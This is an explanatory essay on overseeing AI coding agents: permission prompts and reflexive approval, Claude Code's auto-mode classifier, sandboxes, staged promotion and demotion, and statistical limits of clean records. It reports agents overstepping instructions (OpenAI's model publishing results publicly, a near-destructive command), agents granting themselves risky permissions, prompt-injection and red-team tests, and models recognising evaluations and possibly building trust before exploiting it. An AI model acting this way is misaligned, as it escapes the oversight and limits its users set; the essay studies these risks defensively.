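In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users approve by reflex, but it acknowledges that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, which a careful reader would also approve.

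The approval rate depends on three numbers:

approval rate = (1 − h)(1 − f) + h · m

Suppose that one request in 100 is harmful and the user refuses 2 percent of the harmless ones. The approval rate is 97 percent if the user catches every harmful request and 98 percent if the user catches none. An approval rate of 93 or 97 percent therefore can't show whether approval works. That depends on the share of harmful requests the user approves, and the simplest way to measure it is to plant harmful requests and count the approvals.

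Anthropic's figures offer one hint that the form of an approval request matters. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may be about taste in software design rather than safety, but they show that Claude Code can present decisions in a way that leads users to disagree with it.

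### Experiments with planted requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

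The testers had less to lose than ordinary users, because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing prompts with an automatic check. But even if ordinary users caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were part of the task. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond it. One group had to approve every action. For another, a model had already approved some actions and left the rest to the user. The last group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four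 categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

| Who decided | Average number of prompts | Extra actions approved when the agent asked | Extra actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the user | 10 | 46% | 54% |
| The user's rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The model had sent all seven extra actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group. The rules did little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. When the agent did ask, people often went against their earlier answers. In 24 of the 56 cases where a participant in the rules group had said beforehand that the agent should never take such an action, the participant approved it anyway.

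Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. Most people allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, and a real traveller might be glad of it. Between a fifth and a half of those asked let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, which is harder to explain. Yan can't say why the rules group approved more. Yan added the last participants to that group without random assignment, but the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants alone.

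Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Almost half said they read the requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent.

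### What one harmful prompt a day costs

Suppose an agent sends 100 prompts a day and one of them is harmful. If q is the share of prompts the approver examines and d is the chance of recognising a harmful prompt on examination, then

expected misses per day = 1 − q · d

The table assumes that d is 0.9 and that examining a prompt takes 30 seconds.

| Approver | Misses per day | Misses in 20 working days | Reading time per day |
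|---|---|---|---|
| Examines all 100 prompts | 0.10 | 2 | 50 minutes |
| Examines one prompt in ten, at random | 0.91 | about 18 | 5 minutes |
| Receives only ten prompts, including the harmful one, and examines them all | 0.10 | 2 | 5 minutes |

By this measure, Anthropic's testers would miss 0.86 harmful prompts a day, close to the result for the approver who reads one prompt in ten. Few people will spend 50 minutes a day reading prompts, and those who try will probably recognise fewer harmful ones as they tire. The arrangement in the last row gives the same protection in a tenth of the time, but only if something else safely handles the other 90 requests.

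### A sandbox with no prompts inside

A sandbox can remove many prompts. An agent working on a copy of the code with no internet access can run tests and rewrite files without asking. It needs approval only to reach something outside the sandbox, and those requests are the ones most worth reading. In the example above, if 90 of the 100 daily prompts concerned work inside the copy, a sandbox would leave 10, moving the approver from the second row to the third.

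The number of prompts a sandbox removes depends on the job. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new capability, and work that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An agent that repairs a build may need to download packages all day. The owner can allow access to the package server alone, but private code could leak through any connection the owner allows.

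A sandbox can also make approvers careless about the requests that still need their approval. Some practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed pay less attention when the agent is in a controlled environment, and 82 percent of those surveyed are more willing to grant permission there. Less caution makes sense for actions inside the sandbox, but not for requests to act outside it. One interviewee's agent, which was supposed to be confined, asked to delete the computer's C drive. When an action would take effect outside the sandbox, the approval prompt should therefore include a prominent warning.

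### A model that screens requests

Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most approval prompts with a check by a *classifier*, another model that decides whether to allow or block each action. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, skip this check. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review them later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier.

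The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier considers the action again with more reasoning. Anthropic published the errors in both directions:

| Error | Test material | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a harmless action | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
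| Allows an action that goes too far | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Allows private data to leave | 1,000 artificial attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The more careful stage wrongly blocks about 800 fewer of every 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

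In the study of 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands. It allowed 116, and the testers had caught only 6 of those. Having an equally tired person review the commands the classifier allowed would therefore have added very little protection, though a person who received only a few prompts might do better.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had already flagged and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode, differences between them or their work may explain part of the gap.

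Auto mode does worse on harder tests. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an independent stress test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the dangerous actions. Many of these actions were edits to files in the project folder, and such edits never reach the classifier. The figure isn't an estimate for everyday work, but the test shows that an edit may do damage before version control is used to undo it, for instance if the file controls a live system.

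Auto mode also had a perfect score in a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, with none of 720 attempts succeeding against any of three Claude models. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average even without permission checks, so little of this result is due to the classifier.

The screening model should be separate from the agent, because approving a request can help the agent finish its task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone and answer its permission pop-ups themselves. Their average grant rates for the riskier requests ranged from 21 percent for a GPT model to 64 percent for a Gemini model.

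A classifier is a clear improvement for people who would otherwise approve by reflex or switch prompts off, though Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request. The company made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, but its launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommends using it in isolated environments. Combining the classifier with a sandbox is therefore better than using either alone.

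### Fewer and clearer questions

*Batching* combines several requests into one decision. In the budget model of Parkinson and colleagues, for example, an agent's owner receives a single message. A plan similarly covers many actions, and Claude Code's users do reject plans. Timing also matters. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred checks during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

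But Android's installation screen also batched permission requests, and few people read it. It listed every permission an app might ever use, before the user had any reason to care, and the user couldn't refuse individual items. A useful batch is short, covers one task, and lets the approver refuse part of it. It should also put the riskiest request first, because a single harmful request is easy to miss among twenty harmless ones.

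Approvers also need to know what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review was a factor in 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

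The agent can easily supply an explanation, but it may be mistaken, or it may be repeating an attacker's text. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools from the classifier for this reason. When the company tried including them, the classifier did worse on the cases of overreach. People may respond differently from a model, but they have the same reason for caution. A safer prompt takes its facts from the user, the tool gateway and the service. For the GitHub agent that repairs a build, it might contain:

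| Line in the prompt | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Task: "repair the failing build" | The user's own message |
| Will change two files in a public repository | The tool gateway, which reads the call |
| Has read text by strangers in this session | The gateway's log |
| You can undo this | The service's version history |
| Agent's reason (not checked): "the test uses an old setting" | The agent |

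When the gateway can't determine a script's effects in advance, it can run the script on a copy of the files and show the approver what changed, or mark the effects as unknown.

With *permission by designation*, the user grants access to something by choosing it, so the system doesn't have to ask a separate question. When a user attaches a file to an email, for example, the system displays a list of files and gives the program access only to the one the user picks. Felt and colleagues mention a proposal of this kind, by Roesner and others, as an alternative to warnings, though they didn't test it. With an agent, Dana the accountant could drag one invoice into the conversation instead of approving access to the Invoices folder. She is unlikely to do this by reflex, because she has to choose the file to get the work done.

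The method suits tasks where the user knows in advance what the agent will need. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs a supplier's address, it has to ask Dana to pick the record. Like any approval, the choice has to happen somewhere the agent can't control. By choosing an invoice, Dana gives the agent permission to read it but not to send it to anyone.

### When a person must decide

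*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a useful order for these checks. Rules that forbid an action come first, rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides on whatever remains. The rules depend on whether someone can undo the action and how much damage it could do.

When an action is both serious and hard to undo, a person entitled to approve it should always decide. Such actions include making large payments, deleting data that has no backup, publishing private material, and changing systems that customers depend on. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A person should also decide on any change to the agent's limits or to the rules that screen its requests, because a mistake there affects every later decision.

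Asking a person for approval is a poor choice when the answer should always be no. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62 percent of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent said they would never give it full administrator rights. They can exclude these permissions from the agent's ceiling, so that nobody can grant them in a moment of inattention. In Yan's simulation, a "never" rule for private information would have prevented every unwanted reading of it without blocking any of the assigned work, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

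For the most serious actions, the approver can carry out the step themselves instead of approving it. Two of the practitioners interviewed prefer to do this, one for deleting files and the other for changing system settings. This takes longer, but a person who deletes a database themselves will notice that they are deleting it.

### Signs that approval has become a formality

The most direct test is to plant a harmful request, as Anthropic did, and see whether the approver refuses it. The planted request must have no effect if approved. Approvers should know that these tests happen but not when, and the tests should be rare enough not to add to their workload. A single result is weak evidence, but an approver who catches only 3 of 20 planted requests is plainly not checking.

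The ordinary log contains other signs:

- The approver answers faster than anyone could read. A request of 40 words takes about ten seconds.
- The approval rate is the same for deleting files as for reading them.
- Refusals become rarer as the day goes on, although the requests are similar.
- Users write rules so broad that nothing dangerous reaches them, or switch the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with the permission checks bypassed, and many users had rules that let the agent run any Python program.

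An organisation can also use Felt and colleagues' laboratory method of asking approvers, just after a decision, to describe what they approved. Asking whether they feel in control is much less informative, because all three of Yan's groups reported a high degree of control, including the one that approved two thirds of the unrequested actions it was shown.

Telling approvers to be more careful probably won't help for long, because they will face just as many prompts the next day. It makes more sense to look through the log for the requests that take up most of their time and move those into a sandbox or settle them with a fixed policy.

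## Deciding when the baseline should rise

Suppose the GitHub agent has needed write access for 14 of its last 20 tasks, and its owner, who approved a lease each time, is tired of the requests. Before ending them by adding write access to the baseline, the owner has to decide whether the agent regularly needs the permission and whether it is safe for the agent to hold it all the time. The log of grants helps answer the first question but not the second.

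The elastic least privilege model treats the two questions separately. Parkinson and colleagues propose a regular audit that counts the grants in the log. If the agent has leased the same permission in at least θ of its last n tasks, the owner receives a proposal to add it to the baseline. With θ = 12 and n = 20, the GitHub agent's write access qualifies. The owner also receives proposals to remove baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used during a review period. Parkinson and colleagues don't specify θ or n, but suggest replaying old logs to find values that suit an organisation.

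They treat frequent use as evidence that the work needs the permission, not that permanent access is safe. The proposed baseline must therefore stay within the ceiling and also satisfy a second policy, which can forbid permanent access even where temporary access is allowed. For example, the Rule of Two would allow permanent write access to public code, but the second policy could still forbid it because six of the GitHub agent's 20 tasks didn't need it.

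In this model, promotion also takes a permission out of the budget, so the limit on total exposure no longer covers it.

A log full of grants can be weak evidence that an agent needs a higher baseline. The approver may have agreed to every request, and the agent may have chosen powerful tools when weaker ones would have worked. Before raising the baseline, the owner should check whether the agent used each grant and whether a narrower one would have been enough.

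When an agent repeatedly needs the same permission, granting it automatically for a short time is often better than raising the baseline. For example, a fixed policy could grant write access to one repository for 20 minutes whenever the owner's own message asks for a repair. The owner doesn't have to approve each grant, and the agent goes back to read-only access afterwards.

### Other agents that use the newcomer's work

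A permission's safety also depends on who uses the results. Suppose an agent that can't make payments receives permission to write in a folder that a payment agent reads. A prompt injection that fools the first agent can now make it write a false invoice where the payment agent will read it. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one at a time misses such risks.

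In Parisel's model, two agents are linked if one can write to something the other reads, or if they can exchange messages. A link counts only if it spans enough of the organisation. To measure the span, Parisel arranges the organisation's resources in a tree and defines the distance between two different resources as

F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 to 2 according to their sensitivity. If the company is at depth 0 and its departments are at depth 1, two resources in different departments are at least 0.5 apart, and two in the same department are at most 0.25 apart. The security staff choose the threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch any link that gives a path from one department to another.

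The reviewer then follows the links and counts the permissions of every agent reached as part of the first agent's *effective autonomy*. Parisel offers a theory with an illustrative example, and many of the links it counts may never carry a harmful instruction. The theory is most useful for finding the agents a reviewer should look at before a promotion.

### Four stages for an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) summarises some of the proposals researchers have made for levels of AI agent autonomy. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. Morris and colleagues (2024) treat autonomy as a deployment choice, separate from the system's capability. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy.

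A scale of levels doesn't tell an owner when to move an agent from one level to the next. For that, each stage needs an entry requirement and a condition for demotion. For the GitHub agent, they might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence for entry | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Read issues and code in one public repository | Enrolment is complete, and tests with harmless data confirm the limits | Unexplained attempts to reach anything else, which lead to suspension |
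| Draft | Prepare changes in a separate copy | Reviewers find its summaries accurate and can explain every refused call | A draft with changes that the task didn't call for |
| Act with approval | Apply a change after a person approves it | Reviewers have accepted a set number of drafts, some of them from issues with planted injections | A harmful change that reaches the approver, or an approver who misses planted requests |
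| Act alone within limits | Apply small, reversible changes in named folders | Enough clean changes to support the failure rate the owner will accept, and a successful shutdown rehearsal | A serious failure, a run of blocked actions, or a change of model, instructions or tools |

The draft stage is safe only if nothing acts on the drafts automatically. Some projects test every proposed change as soon as it arrives, so a harmful draft could do damage before anyone reads it.

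An agent can be at different stages for different work. It might correct documentation on its own but only draft changes to the release pipeline. A single stage for the whole agent would either hold back the harmless work or give it too much freedom with the pipeline.

Demotion should be easier than promotion. A mistaken demotion delays some work, but the damage from a mistaken promotion may be permanent. Only the owner should promote an agent, but anyone on duty, or a program, should be able to demote it and explain later. Claude Code's auto mode includes an automatic demotion. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. The weakness is that the user may approve by reflex.

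### How much a clean record proves

The last stage in the table requires "enough clean changes", and the number is larger than most people expect. Let p be the chance that any one action fails. If the actions are independent, the chance that n of them all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

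(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day, the bound works out as follows:

| Clean actions so far | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every ten days |

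After 300 clean actions, the owner can't tell a nearly perfect agent from one that fails 1% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the owner needs about 30,000 clean actions. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day gets there in a month, but one that takes 20 a day needs more than four years. Approving all 30,000 actions at 30 seconds each would take a person 250 hours.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The owner then needs roughly 47,000 actions in total to show the same bound of 1 in 10,000.

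After a failure, the owner should restart the count only if somebody has changed the agent. Otherwise the owner should count every action, including the failures. An agent that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing any given 300 actions without a failure. But if the owner restarts the count after every failure and promotes the agent at its first clean run of 300, the agent will qualify after about 1,940 actions on average, or about two days at 1,000 actions a day.

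The record also omits failures that nobody notices. If reviewers catch only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d · n). The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands. If reviewers caught failures at that rate, 300 actions with no recorded failures would be compatible with a failure rate of about 7 percent.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that future actions resemble the past ones and that each action is a separate trial. Agents often violate both assumptions.

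Counting whole tasks is safer than counting single actions, although the count grows more slowly. A hundred edits in one session may all depend on the same early decision, so they provide much less evidence than a hundred separate tasks. Counting single actions can also hide failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a sequence of individually acceptable steps can produce a result nobody would have approved.

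The owner needs new evidence before raising the baseline to cover a new kind of work, since thirty thousand accurate summaries are little evidence of how well an agent repairs code. The owner also needs new evidence when the supplier replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different agent. The version field in the enrolment record shows when the model has changed. The same requirement applies to a device after a firmware update that adds functions.

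A low failure rate in ordinary use doesn't show how well an agent resists attacks, because attackers don't choose their text at random. An agent can complete 30,000 actions without meeting a prompt injection and then follow the first one it reads. Once attackers find wording that works, they can reuse it. The owner therefore needs a separate test with planted attacks. To test auto mode, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic warns that neither these attacks nor the 7 percent miss rate represents ordinary use.

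Finally, a failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. One failure in 10,000 is tolerable if it means mislabeling an issue, but not if it means deleting a live database. To show a rate below one in a million, the owner would need about three million clean actions, and one failure along the way might be the disaster the owner wanted to prevent. A clean record therefore can't justify permanent permission for actions as harmful as deleting a live database.

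### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

A newcomer may also have a reason to build a clean record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party can demonstrate reliability only through actions, so they benefit from providing accurate information or useful services until others believe them. Sobel also describes situations in which they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how agencies manage intelligence sources, likewise note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

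A simple calculation shows why the size of a promotion matters. Suppose a hostile newcomer can do damage worth 1 today and be caught, or behave well and do damage worth S after a promotion. If q is the chance of getting the promotion, waiting pays when

q · S > 1

If the promotion raises the stakes a hundredfold, a hostile newcomer gains more by waiting whenever q is above 1 percent, but if it only doubles them, q has to be above 50 percent. So smaller steps give the newcomer more reason to act early, when it can do less damage. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a related result for partners who don't know each other's motives. In the efficient arrangements, the stakes start low and grow over time, and good and bad partners separate quickly.

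These models assume a party that plans ahead, such as an intruder who takes over a camera and can leave the picture working normally for months, or a supplier who intends to add harmful code to a tool once enough people rely on it.

It is much less clear whether AI models plan in this way. But even without a long-term plan, a model can build up a misleading record if it behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. This shows that the models could often tell the difference when asked, but not that they behaved better in the tests.

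An owner can reduce this risk by running unannounced tests during ordinary work, using realistic files. Monitoring should also continue after promotion, because an agent at the top stage has no further promotion to wait for. The limits at that stage have to be tight enough that the owner could accept the damage if the agent's good record turned out not to predict its behavior.

### Why newcomers pay for other people's misconduct

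Limited starting permissions are hard on honest newcomers, but Friedman and Resnick (2001) explain in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* why people may distrust newcomers anyway. On the internet, someone with a bad reputation can return under a new name within minutes, and nobody can tell that person from a real newcomer.

They analyse a game in which players meet at random and each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gains 1, and if both defect, neither gains anything. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before.

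If names are permanent, players can cooperate with newcomers and punish only those who broke the rules, so everybody has a reason to cooperate. But if new names are free, a player can defect, collect 2, change names and do it again in the next round. Veterans can protect themselves by defecting against each newcomer, who cooperates and accepts the loss. An honest player takes this loss once and then gains 1 a round, but veterans never cooperate with a cheat who keeps changing names.

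Having veterans defect against cooperating newcomers is wasteful, because each pair gains a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would gain if both cooperated. But Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves substantially more cooperation than this one. Distrust of newcomers is therefore a consequence of letting people change names easily, even if most newcomers are honest.

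They also describe a real online support group for parents of premature babies, which discovered that one member had invented her story. The group then asked members for information so a coordinator could verify that they were parents, and the suspicion put off some newcomers.

A team whose AI agent has lost its write access can enrol the same model, instructions and tools under another name with almost no effort or expense. Friedman and Resnick consider two remedies for this problem among people. The first is to make new names harder to get, but entry fees also exclude honest people who expect to gain little, and deliberately slow registration wastes everyone's time. The second is a certificate that gives each person one lasting identifier per community without revealing who they are.

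A camera's factory certificate is close to a lasting identifier. The organisation can attach an agent's record to its design and responsible owner instead of its name, so that re-enrolling the agent doesn't erase a demotion. Parkinson and colleagues use similar reasoning when they make sub-agents share the budget and session history of the agent that started them.

Keeping one record for each agent design, rather than for each copy, can also shorten the time honest agents spend with limited permissions. If a team starts a second copy with the same model, instructions and tools for the same kind of work, the first copy's record is good evidence about the second, so the second can start at the stage the first one reached. For the same reason, a serious failure by one copy should demote all of them.

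### Promotion by score: Google's device tiers

Explicit promotion takes people's time, and an organisation with 100,000 laptops can't hold a review for each. Google's BeyondCorp, which controls employees' access without relying on a trusted office network, uses tiers that a program assigns. The process has four steps:

1. An inventory service collects information about the state of every known device.
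2. A program called the Trust Inferer continuously analyses that state. As BeyondCorp's *A New Approach to Enterprise Security* explains, it determines the highest tier the device can use.
3. The organisation assigns each service a minimum tier according to how sensitive its data is. Reading and writing can have different minimums, according to Google's *Mobility best practice in connected workspaces*.
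4. When a request arrives, a central program combines the policy, the device's tier, the requested resource and the current credentials into a yes or no. *BeyondCorp* (2016) describes how gateways then enforce the answer.

According to Google, as quoted in SecurityWeek, an Android device that the company fully manages can reach more sensitive data than an employee's own phone with a separate work profile, which gets a lower access tier.

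Google's experience also shows how tiers can confuse people. Google lets users choose a tier, and those who want more access may have to accept more restrictions on how they configure the device (Google, 2019). The company began with four tiers, from untrusted to highly privileged. Employees understood the two extremes but couldn't work out which tier to choose. Google found that more tiers allow more precise rules but cause more confusion. For the same reason, an organisation should use only a few stages for its agents.

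Scoring works well for laptops because a program can measure the things that matter, such as whether the company manages the device. If the device's condition gets worse, its tier can fall automatically. Inspecting an agent's settings doesn't show whether it will follow an injected instruction, so its score has to rely mainly on past behaviour. This brings back the problems of small samples and good conduct that is easy to produce.

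A careless approver promotes one agent too early, while a fault in a scoring program can promote thousands of devices at once. Google therefore recommends alarms that go off when the system raises or lowers the trust of too many machines together. For agents, it is sensible to use a score to demote them automatically and to decide when they are eligible for promotion, but to have a person approve each promotion and to record that person's name in the log.

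### How users give agents more freedom

In practice, most people extend an agent's autonomy without counting anything. Anthropic studied how users of Claude Code change their habits as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

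Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise agents as they gain experience, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading, noting that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones.

The reasons for the interruptions support a cautious reading. In 32 percent of them, the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were paying attention mainly to the quality of the work. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions it sampled from its wider customer base were irreversible, although a model classified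 those actions with access to only part of each customer's system.

The trend may partly reflect the product's design at the time. Claude Code asked for approval by default, so people who preferred fewer prompts needed time to find the setting that reduced them. Software is also unusually easy to check, and Anthropic expects the same shift to be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

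Many users have also raised the baseline with a standing rule. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic. Five percent allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed a program such as Python to run any code, which has much the same effect. These users were tired of the prompts, which shows a need for broader permissions but doesn't show that granting them is safe. Auto mode ignores such broad rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

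Anthropic's own decision to make auto mode the default was more deliberate. The company tested the mode first and let large organisations choose for themselves, which gave their administrators time to review the change. Replacing the prompts is justified because auto mode does better than users who approve by reflex, but an owner still has to decide whether the remaining failure rate is acceptable for a particular job.

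### How OpenAI withdrew and partly restored access

OpenAI described a demotion in July 2026. The company had built a model to work alone for long periods and first released it to its own staff for limited, monitored use. The model behaved in ways that the existing tests hadn't revealed. In one case, it was told to post results only on the company's internal Slack, but it also published them on a public GitHub page.

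OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model further, including to remember its instructions during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done.

OpenAI then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. The company restored only limited access, with monitoring, and several weeks later reported no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

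The sequence is a good template for demotion. OpenAI started with a few closely watched users, so it could find the failures and withdraw access before more people depended on the model. The new tests came from real failures, and the model didn't get wider access than before.

The evidence for restoring access is harder to judge, because OpenAI didn't publish how many situations it replayed or how many sessions have run since. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate even a 3/n bound. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model might not repeat the same mistake in a replay, so a clean replay doesn't always mean that the safeguards worked. And one of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine. It did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. The damage a failure could have caused is a better basis for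 deciding on promotion than the damage it did cause.
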